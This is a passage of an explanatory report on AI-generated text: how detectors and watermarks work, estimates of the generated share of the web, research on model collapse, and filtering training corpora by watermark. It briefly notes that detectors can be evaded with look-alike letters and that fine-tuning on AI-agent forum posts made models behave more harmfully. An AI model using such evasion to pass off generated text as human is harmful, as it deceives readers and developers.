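Mikros cites these detectors' high false positive rates for non-native English writers and points out that people can evade them by replacing letters with identical-looking ones from another alphabet. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI.

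Word-frequency studies compare how often certain words appear before and after chatbots became common, without judging individual texts. Suppose "quietly" used to appear in 1 percent of articles and now appears in 4 percent, while it appears in 16 percent of comparable generated articles. The word is then a very weak detector, with a detection rate of 16 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent, and the correction formula gives a generated share of (4 − 1) / (16 − 1), or 20 percent.

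The accuracy of the estimate depends on those two rates. It would be too high if human writers have picked up the word from generated text, and too low if newer models use the word less. Researchers can reduce the problem by using many words at once, but they have no key to check whether a change in vocabulary came from models.

| Method | Share of a collection | Model behind a passage | User | Text from before watermarking |
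|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark without a message | Yes, for marked text | Usually only the company | No | No |
| Company's stored answers | Yes, for its own text | Yes | Yes, if it keeps account data | Yes, if it kept the answers |
| Style-based detector | Yes | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| Word frequencies | Yes | No | No | Yes |

### How much of the web is generated?

The most thorough recent estimate, from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), is that in August 2026 about 24 percent of pages on the crawlable web contained text that a model had generated or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

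They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the public web. Developers often train models on this archive. They tested every page with Open Pangram, a style-based detector, and also tested the pages containing English with a second detector, Binoculars. They then used a statistical model to correct for both detectors' errors and weight the sample to match the whole archive.

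| Pages in August 2026 | Estimated share with generated or edited text |
|---|---|
| All | 24% |
| English only | 33% |
| No English | 17% |
| .com addresses | 30% |
| .edu and .gov addresses | 6% |
| Most central sites in the web's link network | 12% |
| Least central sites | 28% |

The least central sites include small businesses, local organizations and personal pages. Someone who browsed the web by following links would therefore see less generated text than the overall figure suggests.

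The correction for false positives made a large difference. The researchers had set Open Pangram's threshold for a false positive rate of 1 percent on test collections. They then ran it on real pages from 30 snapshots taken before 2022, when very little generated text was online. It flagged 4.5 percent of English pages and 28.5 percent of pages that combined English with another language. Visokay and colleagues suspect that website templates caused many of these errors.

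The researchers estimate that 20 percent of the bilingual pages contained generated or edited text in August 2026. If Open Pangram finds 72 percent of the pages with such text and its false positive rate is unchanged, about six in ten of its flags on bilingual pages are false. The estimate can still be useful, but a flag is weak evidence about any one of these pages.

The detection rate is less certain because nobody has a large set of ordinary web pages known to be generated. The researchers measured it on test collections instead, where Open Pangram found between 66 and 100 percent of generated or edited English texts. It found only 36 percent of the texts in a non-English collection written by models from around 2023. A newer commercial detector found 71 percent of the same texts. If Open Pangram now found 71 percent of generated non-English pages, the estimate for non-English pages would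 fall from 17 to roughly 9 percent.

Binoculars provided little independent support, since it performed close to chance on the web pages. The researchers' 95 percent range for the overall share, 22.9 to 24.4 percent, seems too narrow because it relies on the detection rate being about the same on the web as on the test collections.

The estimate also leaves out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, content behind logins and most large social media platforms, so it doesn't cover the posts and short reviews that make up much of what people read online.

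Visokay and colleagues cite an audit by Russell and colleagues of 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in the summer of 2025. About 9 percent showed signs of AI use, mostly in small local papers. Visokay and colleagues also cite the marketing firm Graphite, which found that the generated share of newly published English articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. The generated share of all pages can still rise during such a period, because new pages keep joining or replacing older ones written by people.

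No published study appears to have used a deployed watermark to measure the spread of generated text. Only Google's mark had been in use for long by August 2026, and outside researchers still need permission to use the companies' text detectors. A researcher with access could estimate false positives the way Visokay and colleagues did. Pages archived before a company started watermarking can't contain its mark, so running the detector on them would give the false positive rate for the key in use, on the same kinds of pages as the later survey.

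## Does training on generated text harm later models?

If about a quarter of crawlable web pages contain text that models generated or edited, a developer who trains on the web also trains on the output of earlier models. This could lead to model collapse, a loss of quality or variety in models trained repeatedly on such output. Researchers can easily produce collapse by training on generated data alone. But the web mixes human and generated text, and the results of training on such mixtures range from clear harm to clear benefit.

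### Why variety shrinks

The simplest example of model collapse uses numbers instead of text. Start with n numbers drawn from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and repeat three steps:

1. Compute the mean and variance of the n numbers.
2. Draw n new numbers from a normal distribution with that mean and variance.
3. Discard the old numbers and go back to step 1 with the new ones.

If the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean, it comes out slightly too small, because that mean lies closer to the sample than the true mean does. Its expected value is

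E[new variance] = (1 − 1/n) × old variance

With n = 100, the variance is expected to fall by 1 percent per round, which leaves about 37 percent (0.99¹⁰⁰) of the original after 100 rounds.

Rare values disappear first. At the start, 32 percent of the numbers are more than one standard deviation from the mean, and one in 370 is more than three away. Once the variance has dropped to 37 percent of its original value, about 10 percent of new numbers still lie beyond the original one-deviation mark, but only one in 1.4 million lies beyond the original three-deviation mark. A sample of 100 will almost never include values that extreme, so the next fit can't take them into account.

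These figures are for a fixed mean, but the mean also drifts because each round starts from the previous round's slightly wrong estimate. After 100 rounds, the mean is typically off by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

The standard correction, dividing by n − 1 instead of n, keeps the variance constant from round to round when averaged across many runs. In a typical run, the variance still shrinks because each round multiplies it by a random factor that averages one, and a rise of 10 percent followed by a fall of 10 percent leaves 99 percent of the original value. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that even with the correction, the variance goes to zero with probability one.

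Larger samples slow the process. With a million numbers per round, an expected loss of 1 percent takes about 10,000 rounds. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) treat the repeated fits as a random walk whose steps get smaller as the sample gets larger. They show that, for unbiased estimates, the sample must grow faster than linearly with the number of rounds to prevent collapse. If it grows only linearly, the sum of the squared steps grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no upper limit.

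Rare words can disappear when a model is trained on generated text. Suppose a surname makes up one word in a million, and a model generates a million words at that rate. The chance that the surname never appears is 37 percent. If it doesn't appear, a next model that only copied the text's word frequencies could never write it. Real language models give some probability to words that are rare in their training data, so they lose them more gradually. But they also introduce other errors, because their structure and training are imperfect.

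### The study that made the worry prominent

Shumailov and colleagues published their proof in *Nature* in July 2024, together with an experiment on language models. They fine-tuned (further trained) OPT-125m, a small Meta model with 125 million parameters, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. The continuations formed a collection as large as the original, and they trained the next generation on it. They continued to the ninth generation and ran the whole experiment five times.

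They measured the results in perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered OPT-125m's perplexity from 115 to 34, meaning the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. When later generations trained only on generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also saw a random 10 percent of the original articles, performance worsened only slightly.

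The later models produced more text to which the first model would assign a high probability, as the example with numbers would suggest. They also produced text that the first model would almost never have generated. For example, given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

A perplexity of 62 is still far better than the 115 the model scored before fine-tuning, so these models had learned part of the task. The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for a highly likely continuation instead of drawing tokens at random. This probably made the narrowing worse. Much of the output was repetitive, but penalizing repetition doubled the later models' perplexity compared with the original experiment.

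### Replacing old data or adding to it

In the harsher version of the *Nature* experiment, generated text replaced all the original data. In practice, the original text stays on the web after a model is trained, so *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer et al., 2024) compared replacement with accumulation, in which each model trains on the original data plus all the text generated since.

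Researchers trained small language models from scratch, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. After each round, the latest model generated a new collection of the same size. When this collection replaced the previous one, the next model's error on stories like the originals rose from round to round. When the researchers added it to all the earlier collections instead, the error stayed level or fell. To check whether the amount of text explained the difference, they also replaced the data with a larger generated collection each round. The models still got worse, but more slowly. Sampling tokens at a low temperature made the models get worse faster when the data was replaced.

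GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment was also generated, though by much stronger models. The experiment tests the effect of adding weak models' output to better text, but it can't show whether human writing has variety that the original stories lacked.

For simple linear models, the same paper has a proof that accumulation keeps the error bounded. Under replacement, each round adds a fresh error as large as the first. Under accumulation, the newest data in round i is only about 1/i of the total, so its squared error counts for only 1/i² as much. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table gives the size of the error relative to the first round:

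| Rounds | Replace, same amount of data | Replace, growing amount of data | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | At most 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | At most 1.63 |

Accumulation also prevents collapse in the example with numbers. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Collapse or Thrive?* that with 100 new numbers per round, the expected variance levels off at about 98 percent of its original value instead of falling to zero.

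However, the amount of text may grow faster than developers' computing power, which would prevent them from training on all of it. Kazdan and colleagues therefore also tested models that train on a fixed-size sample from the growing pool. These models' error rose faster than under full accumulation but more slowly than under replacement, and it usually leveled off.

When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated their experiment with models that generate images of faces, the error rose slowly even when they added generated data to the original data instead of replacing it. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but rarer details such as glasses and accessories seemed to disappear.

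A stable error also means that a model trained on ten times as much data as the first one performs only about as well. With ten times as much human text, a developer would expect clear progress. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) proves that, in its setting, accumulation can't improve performance over the rounds.

Other theoretical work reaches similar conclusions about mixing real and generated data. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that collapse is unavoidable when models train only on generated data, and estimates how much generated data a mixture can contain before collapse sets in. *A Theoretical Perspective* (Fu, 2025) finds that a constant proportion of real data is enough for training to stabilize over successive models. Both results address whether models keep getting worse indefinitely, but not how much better they would have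 been without the generated text.

### How much harm can a small share do?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, compare a mixture with purely real data and find that even a generated share of 1 percent can cause what they call collapse. Their proof concerns linear regression, in which a model learns to predict a number from d input values. With many examples, the error on real data is approximately

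error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

Here σ² is the noise in the data, n is the number of training examples and p is the share of those examples that are generated. c² measures how far the rule behind the generated data differs from the true one. More data shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged, so the error stops falling at p²c². "Collapse" here means that additional data no longer helps, not that the model's output turns to nonsense.

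If σ² = 1, d = 1,000 and c² = 0.1, a value of c² that the researchers treat as high-quality generated data, a 1 percent generated share sets the floor at 0.00001. The first term falls to that level only with 100 million examples, so a developer with less data would hardly notice the floor. With a larger share, the floor matters at far fewer examples because it depends on the square of the generated share, p, so halving p cuts the floor to a quarter.

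The formula also shows when removing generated data is worth the loss of examples. Suppose 24 percent of the examples are generated, and a perfect filter could remove all of them and nothing else:

| Examples before filtering | Error if the developer keeps everything | Error after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.056 | 0.066 |
| 200,000 | 0.011 | 0.007 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.0063 | 0.0007 |

Generated examples help when a developer has little data because they reduce noise. Once data is plentiful, the examples' systematic error outweighs this benefit, and the developer should remove them.

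Kazdan and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 2B on example answers. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding about a thousand generated ones improved the results. With more real examples, adding generated ones almost always made the model worse. In some cases, removing all the generated data helped more than doubling the real data did.

Evidence from language models trained from scratch is weaker. Dohmatob and colleagues used a model with 124 million parameters to write children's stories, mixed these with its original training stories, and trained new models on the mixture. Even moderate shares of generated stories made the new models improve more slowly as the amount of training text grew. The researchers expected the error to level off eventually, but the experiment didn't reach that point. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, in *How to Synthesize Text Data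 without Model Collapse?*, also trained models on different mixtures and found that performance fell as the generated share rose.

Using a larger model may not prevent this harm. In *Strong Model Collapse*, deeper models trained on generated stories alone did better than shallower ones up to about 10 billion tokens, but worse beyond about 30 billion. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) reports a similar effect in models trained on mixtures of Wikipedia text and the output of a small, older model. The larger models were harmed more than the smaller ones when training was short or of medium length.

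Dohmatob and colleagues define "synthetic" data in their theory as any data that differs systematically from the test data. Under this theory, human writing that differs in this way does the same damage as machine-generated text. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) illustrates this with posts from Moltbook, a forum where AI agents write nearly everything. Models fine-tuned on these posts became less factual and more likely to behave in harmful ways, but the same amount of text from Reddit had comparable effects. Without such a comparison, researchers could easily attribute harm to the text's machine origin when the cause was low quality or an unsuitable subject.

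### What counts as collapse?

Part of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some require the error to grow without limit, others include any increase in error, and others refer to the loss of rare cases. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) defines collapse as a change in how quickly a model improves with more data.

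Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same result shows collapse. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. The team that ran it considered this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues say the *Nature* paper also uses more than one definition of collapse. It first defines collapse as the loss of rare cases followed by convergence to something unlike the original data. But its theorem about the normal distribution also includes an error that grows without limit, which comes from the drifting mean rather than the loss of rare values.

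Schaeffer and colleagues then ask which experiments resemble the way companies train large models. Companies use more data and computing power for each new model, filter their data with increasing care, and keep the old data when new data arrives. Under these conditions, they expect models to lose some rare cases, but they don't expect error to increase catastrophically or without limit. They can't say how many rare cases models will lose or how quickly, and they note that the loss may affect minority groups most.

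One of their arguments for calm is less convincing than the rest because it considers only the loss of every word but one, which is far too late a point to start worrying. In a model that only copies word frequencies, the time this takes grows with the amount of data, and for the amount of public text it comes to trillions of generations. In the same model, a word that appears once in the data has a 37 percent chance of vanishing in the next generation.

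Rylan Schaeffer is an author of this paper and of both papers on accumulation, so the three aren't independent evidence. Their main point still holds, which is that the most dramatic results come from experiments that throw away the human data.

*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) reports that repeated training on generated medical text and images narrowed the range of abnormalities in the data and made diagnosis less reliable. Producing more generated text didn't prevent the decline, but mixing in real data reduced it. Most patients have common conditions, so a model could do well on average and still perform poorly for patients with rare ones.

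### Why developers generate training data on purpose

Some researchers warn about training on generated text, but developers produce very large amounts of it for that purpose. They do so because good human text is limited, and because a model can rewrite a badly written web page clearly, recast it as questions and answers, or write exercises on a subject the web covers poorly.

In the largest controlled comparison, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. The human text came from Common Crawl. A model with 7 billion parameters produced the generated text by either rephrasing real web pages or writing new textbook chapters from a few keywords.

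| Training data | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| One third rephrased pages, two thirds web text | Reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster with large amounts of data |
| Rephrased pages only | No faster |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web text | Better only after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web text | Worse |
| Textbooks only | Clearly worse |

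The best share of rephrased text in the training data was around 30 percent. For generated textbooks, it was often below 5 percent in small models and rose with scale. Text from a model with 70 billion parameters was no better for training than text from one with 8 billion, and sometimes worse.

These results contradict the idea that any generated text must limit a model's performance. When Kang and colleagues projected their results to unlimited data and model size, every mixture did better than web text alone. The regression theory assumes that real data is a perfect sample of what the model will be tested on, but raw web pages are full of clutter. A rephrased page may therefore be better training material than the original, even though its vocabulary is slightly narrower.

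The comparison favors generated text because the web pages were unfiltered. A developer who already selects good pages would probably gain less from rephrasing. Kang and colleagues also tested only one generation of training and judged the models mostly by average error, which can hide the loss of rare knowledge.

Some developers now generate text specifically to train models. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) introduces FinePhrase, a public collection of 486 billion tokens of rephrased web text. To address concerns about model collapse, its developers start every text from a real page and mix the results with original web data. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model trained on natural text, augmented web pages, corrected solutions to existing problems, and tasks and solutions generated from scratch. *It's All Training* (2026) describes its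 recipe as "fully synthetic" in its title.

### Checked data and unlabeled web text

A developer who generates training data knows which model wrote it, what instructions that model was given and how much of the data goes into the training mixture. Often the developer can also check the data, for instance by running a program or comparing the answer to a math problem with the known solution. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* presents the outside information from such checks as the key to avoiding collapse. The check can come from a person or a better model, and it gives the next model information that the previous one lacked.

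Suppose a model answers 1,000 problems and gets 30 percent of them wrong. If a check passes all 700 right answers and 2 percent of the wrong ones, 706 answers remain, and fewer than 1 percent of them are wrong.

Checking generated answers removes errors, but it can also reduce variety. If half the problems are easy and half are hard, and the model solves 95 percent of the easy ones but only 10 percent of the hard ones, nine in ten correct answers will be to easy problems. The developer has to restore the balance, for example by having the model try the hard problems many more times.

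Generated text on the web comes without any of this information. It may be a carefully edited report or one of ten thousand nearly identical product pages, and may come from a model several years old. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) includes this uncertainty in its mathematical setting. Each round adds imitations to the natural data, and nobody can be certain where any one example came from.

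People do some checking of generated text when they publish only the answers they like or correct mistakes first. But what gets published also depends on what attracts clicks, and fluent false statements can easily do that. Visokay and colleagues found that about four-fifths of the growth in pages with generated or edited text came from sites on the edge of the web's link network. A developer who prefers well-linked sites will therefore collect less of this text than one who takes everything, but will also miss small sites written by people.

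### What knowing the origin is worth

The case for removing generated text is strongest when a developer has plenty of human text and the generated text is unchecked, repetitive or from weak models. It is much weaker for languages and specialized subjects with few human documents, where generated text may fill gaps. A filter that removed all generated text would also discard good machine translations and human articles that a model only polished.

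Even developers who keep generated text can use it better if they know where it came from. They could limit its share of the training data, since 30 percent may help where 67 percent hurts. They could check the facts in generated pages more strictly, or keep only one of many similar answers from the same model. They could also give generated text less weight in training, although Dohmatob and colleagues calculate that the best weight is close to zero when real data is plentiful and the generated data is poor.

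The order of training can also matter. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* reports that models trained first on high-quality generated text and then on a limited amount of real text did better than models trained on the real text alone. This benefit grew with the amount of generated text. To train in this order, a developer needs to know which text was generated.

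*SynthSentry* (2026) points out that proposed remedies for model collapse assume that the developer controls the whole process, knows which model generated the data, or has labels for it. None of these conditions normally holds for a page collected from the web.

One way to avoid the problem is to train on text collected before chatbots became common. Shumailov and colleagues think this gives an advantage to companies that collected their data early, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading companies already have such collections. But these collections don't cover later events, new software or recent changes in language. For newer text, Shumailov and colleagues suggest that the companies that build and deploy models share the information needed to trace its origin.

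## How well can watermarks filter a training corpus?

By 2011, website owners were using free services such as Google Translate to publish their pages in other languages. The companies running these services also collected translated pages from the web to train their next systems, so they risked teaching a new system the mistakes of the old one. *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction* (Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues, 2011) proposed a watermark to prevent this.

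To see how common the problem was, the researchers gathered web pages that existed in two languages and searched their source code for automatic translation plug-ins. These plug-ins had produced 50.6 percent of the Tagalog text paired with English, 44.5 percent of the Hindi and 41.9 percent of the Galician, the three highest shares.

### A watermark for machine translation

Translation systems of that time produced many candidate translations of a sentence and ranked them. The watermark uses this choice:

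1. The system lists 100 possible translations of the sentence.
2. It hashes each one into a string of ones and zeros.
3. It picks a translation with many ones, unless that translation is much worse than the best candidate.

The detector hashes the sentences of a document in the same way and counts the ones. In text from any other source, about half the digits should be ones. Suppose the system has two equally good translations for every sentence, and the hash gives eight digits. An ordinary sentence then averages four ones, and the candidate with more ones averages about 4.8. A document of 30 sentences, roughly the average in the French test collection, would have about 144 ones instead of the 120 expected by chance, a difference of three standard deviations.

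If the hash covers a whole sentence, changing one word gives the sentence a new set of digits. Venugopal and colleagues therefore also tried hashing every run of three to five words, so that changing a word affects only the runs that contain it. With runs of one or two words, the detector flagged human writing far too often, because a few common words make up much of any document.

The researchers measured quality in BLEU, which scores how closely a translation matches a human one from 0 to 100, and accepted a loss of 0.2 points. With that loss and a target false positive rate of 5 percent, hashing whole sentences detected 85 percent of the marked French text and over 90 percent of the Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. Hashing short runs of words detected only 77 percent of the French. The experiments used unedited translations, so they don't show how much editing the mark could withstand.

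Google seems to have tried something similar in practice. The Register's *Google admits 'garbage in, garbage out' translation problem* (2014) reported that Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, said the company had tried to fingerprint its translations through choices of words and syntax, but had retired the scheme because it wasn't effective. This description closely fits the 2011 watermark, though the article doesn't name it. The article also doesn't explain whether Google had trouble finding the marks or found them and gained little by it.

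There is some evidence that the gain from filtering could have been small. *Clean Data for Training Statistical MT* (Simard, 2014) tested what a perfect filter would achieve. Simard trained translation systems on human translations, then added up to eight times as much extra data, some of it machine-translated. He had made the machine translations himself, so he could remove them all and retrain the systems. When less than 20 percent of the extra data was machine-translated, removing the machine translations usually made a negligible difference. The benefit grew with the machine-translated share and with the amount of data.

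Whether machine-translated training data harmed a translation system depended on how good the system already was. One system trained on only 12,500 sentence pairs from the European Parliament scored 22.4 BLEU, below the 26.1 of the system that produced the machine translations, and it improved even when all the added data was machine-translated. Another, trained on 200,000 pairs, scored 29.5, and adding machine-translated data only made it worse. Average scores can also miss specific errors. After training on machine-translated medical documents, one system replaced the official term "package leaflet" with "notice".

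Simard's systems were far simpler than today's language models, so the 20 percent figure may not carry over to them.

### From raw pages to tested documents

A developer who filters a web corpus with today's watermarks starts by extracting the readable text from each page and discarding menus, cookie notices and duplicate pages. Repeated text can make the filter repeat the same mistake on many pages. If a cookie notice that appears on 10,000 pages happens to score high, it raises the score of every one of them. Counting each sequence once per page doesn't help with repetition across pages, but the developer can exclude sequences that appear on many different sites.

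Cleaning can also damage the watermark. Converting text to lower case or standardizing its punctuation changes the tokens, so the detector should run before those steps.

Next, the developer checks every page with every available key, using the tokenizer that goes with each key. As Wang and Li observe, training corpora contain text from many years, and tokenizers change over that time. A company that switches to a new key or tokenizer therefore has to keep the old one for as long as it wants to recognize its older text.

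Checking for several keys requires a stricter test for each one. To keep the overall false positive rate at 0.1 percent, five independent tests must each have a rate of 0.02 percent. If scores follow bell curves, a test that detects 80 percent of watermarked pages at the 0.1 percent rate detects 65 percent at 0.02 percent. The extra keys are still useful if they cover much more text. If a single key covers 20 percent of generated pages and the test detects 80 percent of those, the filter removes 16 percent of generated pages. With five keys that together cover 60 percent, and a detection rate of 65 percent, it removes 39 percent.

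Adding up the scores for all keys would avoid the repeated tests. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a watermark from Meta that switches at random between two keys within a text. It works because both keys leave part of the mark in every passage. But a web page usually carries only one company's mark, so with five companies' keys, the other four scores would add only noise. The detection rate in the example would fall from 80 to about 9 percent.

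The developer also has to choose between testing whole documents and passages. When Sander and colleagues diluted marked text tenfold with other text, their search for marked passages still gave clear results, while tests of the whole document failed. But a document of 10,000 tokens has about 50 million possible spans, far too many to check across a large corpus. Bonnerjee, Roy and Karmakar (2025), in *Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models*, describe most earlier methods as too slow for long texts. Their method, WISER, first tests blocks of text and then looks for exact boundaries only near the promising blocks, so its running time grows in proportion to document length.

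The basic test takes little compute because it needs only a tokenizer and a hash. Suppose a developer checks a trillion-token corpus for five SynthID-Text keys, with 30 scores per token for each key. If a processor core computes 10 million scores a second, a thousand cores can compute all 150 trillion scores in just over four hours.

Better tests can take much more compute. Sander and colleagues give more weight to tokens with high entropy, which they estimate by running a second language model on the text. By a common rule of thumb, processing a token takes about two calculations per parameter, and training on it takes six. A model with one billion parameters could therefore process the whole corpus with about a three-hundredth of the compute needed to train a model with 100 billion parameters on it. A developer could reduce this further by using the second model only for documents with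 borderline scores.

### Choosing a threshold

In a hypothetical corpus of one million documents, 40 percent are generated. Of these, 60 percent carry a watermark that the developer can read. The detector finds 80 percent of those, with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent.

The corpus then has 400,000 generated documents, 240,000 of them with readable marks. The filter removes 192,000 of the marked documents, along with about 160 unmarked generated documents and about 600 of the 600,000 human ones. That leaves 207,840 generated and 599,400 human documents, so the generated share falls from 40 to about 26 percent.

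The developer could remove more generated text by loosening the threshold. The table again assumes that scores follow bell curves:

| False positive rate | Detection rate | Generated documents removed | Human documents removed | Generated share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80% | 192,000 | 600 | 26% |
| 1% | 95% | 229,000 | 6,000 | 22% |
| 5% | 99% | 245,000 | 30,000 | 21% |

Raising the false positive rate from 0.1 to 1 percent removes nearly seven more generated documents for each additional human one. Raising it from 1 to 5 percent removes more additional human documents than generated ones. The 5 percent rate used in the 2011 experiments would therefore make sense only if human documents were plentiful or generated ones did a lot of damage.

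The actual losses also depend on the kind of text. Suppose 5 percent of the human documents are Python programs. If the filter flagged them as often as SynthID-Text's learned detector did in Dao and colleagues' tests, it would discard over 10,000 human-written programs. A developer can reduce this risk by setting separate thresholds for code, pages built from templates and each language. It can set them using pages archived before the company began to mark its text.

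Instead of deleting the flagged documents, a developer could give each one a quarter of the normal weight in training. The effective generated share would be about 30 percent, compared with 26 percent if they were deleted, but the model could still learn facts that appear only in those documents. A developer could also put a label at the start of each flagged document, so that the model learns to associate the label with generated text and can later write without the label. With any of these methods, storing the detector's score with each document lets the developer change the threshold without testing the corpus again.

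### Coverage and robustness

A filter removes roughly the product of coverage and detection rate. Let g be the generated share at the start, c the coverage and d the detection rate. If false positives are rare, the generated share that remains is

g(1 − cd) / (1 − gcd)

For a corpus that is 40 percent generated, this gives:

| Coverage | Detection rate | Share of generated documents removed | Generated share afterwards |
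|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 16% | 36% |
| 20% | 100% | 20% | 35% |
| 60% | 80% | 48% | 26% |
| 60% | 100% | 60% | 21% |
| 90% | 50% | 45% | 27% |
| 90% | 80% | 72% | 16% |
| 90% | 100% | 90% | 6% |

At 60 percent coverage, even a perfect detector reduces the generated share only to 21 percent, because 160,000 generated documents have no readable mark. Raising coverage to 90 percent with the old detector reduces it to 16 percent. Coverage and detection rate count equally in the formula, so improving the lower one helps more. If coverage were 90 percent and editing had cut the detection rate to 50 percent, a more robust watermark would help more than marking the remaining generated text.

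Coverage is currently the weaker of the two. Even 60 percent coverage is optimistic for a corpus collected in late 2026, since most companies started watermarking text only this year and don't share their keys. A developer that can detect only its own watermark, which might be on perhaps 15 percent of the generated documents, would reduce the generated share of the corpus from 40 to 37 percent.

The assumed detection rate of 80 percent is reasonable for long pages but high for short ones. If detection scores follow a normal distribution, OpenAI's results for 400-token texts imply a detection rate of about 74 percent at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, and 36 percent when a tenth of the words are replaced with synonyms. For 1,000-token pages with the same editing, the detection rate would be about 89 percent. Because long documents are easier to detect, the filter removes a larger share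 of the generated words than of the generated documents.

It is harder to say how much the next model would benefit from cutting the generated share from 40 to 26 percent. None of the filters in the table would remove the error floor that Dohmatob and colleagues describe. But the floor depends on the square of the generated share, so a cut from 40 to 26 percent lowers it by nearly 60 percent, and a cut to 6 percent lowers it by almost 98 percent. These reductions assume that the remaining generated documents are no worse than those removed.

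### Evidence from retrained models

The best experimental evidence on filtering comes from a style-based detector. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) made documents that looked human-written more likely to appear in the training data, rather than deleting those that looked generated. They tested this on four small models with 124 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

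An earlier version of the study gives detailed results for two of the models, the smallest GPT-2 and a SmolLM2 model with 360 million parameters. Drayson and colleagues fine-tuned each on blocks of Wikipedia text, had it write the second half of every block, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the result. They first repeated this nine times without any filter, using only the newly generated halves as training targets. How much the models deteriorated depended heavily on how the software chose each token. The table gives perplexity, where lower is better:

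| How the software chose tokens | GPT-2 | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on generated text | 29 | 13 |
| Always the most likely token | 83 | 90 |
| Beam search | 78 | 89 |
| Random draw from all tokens | 59 | 15 |
| Random draw at temperature 0.9 | 45 | 24 |
| Random draw from the 50 most likely tokens | 48 | 19 |
| Random draw from the likeliest tokens that make up 95% of the probability | 49 | 22 |

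Drawing from all tokens was the most damaging of the random methods for GPT-2 but nearly harmless for SmolLM2. An experiment with one model and one method could therefore make generated text look very harmful or almost harmless.

They then mixed human and generated text and didn't tell the training program which was which. Their detector had learned from the output of 27 language models. On new subjects and text from GPT-4, which it hadn't seen in training, it was right 86 percent of the time. If it gave a document a probability q of being generated, the program drew that document with a weight proportional to

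(1 − q)^b

where b is at least 1 and makes the selection stricter as it rises. With b = 2, a document that the detector considers 20 percent likely to be generated is 64 times as likely to be drawn as one it considers 90 percent likely. The program could draw the same document up to ten times.

Models trained on the whole mixture got worse over the rounds, while those trained with weighted selection didn't. When half the mixture was human-written, the final perplexity of GPT-2 with sampling from all tokens was 26 percent lower with selection than without it. The reduction was only 1.5 to 4.5 percent in the other three tests with that mixture.

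When half the mixture was human-written, training on the weighted selection also worked better than training on the human text alone. Drayson and colleagues take this as a sign that well-chosen generated text is useful. Repetition may also have contributed, because the program drew one and a half times as many documents as the mixture contained, which is three times the number of human-written documents.

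These results support filtering by origin, but they are weaker evidence for filtering by watermark. The style-based detector could score every document, whereas a watermark test can only identify text with a readable mark. A style-based detector is most likely to miss generated text that reads like human writing, which is probably the least harmful kind. A watermark test misses generated text because it is short, has been edited or came from another company's model, and none of this makes the text good training material. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng et al., 2025) found that even imperfect quality checks can prevent collapse, but a watermark doesn't measure quality.

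Small experiments of this kind can also mislead because of how their software handles random numbers. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on its own output for three rounds. The share of distinct four-word sequences fell from 98 to 15 percent when the software reused random numbers for every prompt in every round, but was still 95 percent when it used new ones in each round. A filter could therefore seem to prevent collapse when it was only correcting a flaw in the setup.

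Researchers have also designed watermarks for filtering images. In *BitMark for Infinity*, Kerner, Meintz and colleagues (2025) designed one so that the owner of Infinity, an image generator, could recognize the generator's images and leave them out of later training. Infinity builds an image from bits, and BitMark applies the green-list scheme to short sequences of bits instead of to tokens. To test an image, the detector turns it back into bits and counts the green sequences, which make up about half of all sequences in unmarked images.

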